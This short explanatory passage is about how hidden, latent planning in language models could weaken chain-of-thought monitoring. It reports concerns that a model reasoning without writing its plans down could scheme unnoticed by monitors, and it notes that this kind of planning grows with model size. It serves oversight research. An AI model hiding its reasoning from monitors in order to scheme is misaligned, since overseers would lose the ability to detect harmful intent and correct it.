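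Unfamiliar ways of reasoning also make a system harder to supervise. People who monitor AI systems often read the chain of thought for signs of harmful intent. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing anything down could scheme without alerting them. The planning that researchers have found in rhymes and short phrases mostly covers a few words, far too little for a scheme. But planning increased with model size in the Qwen family, and a network that runs the same layers repeatedly could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. People monitoring such models would have to examine the activations as well as the text.
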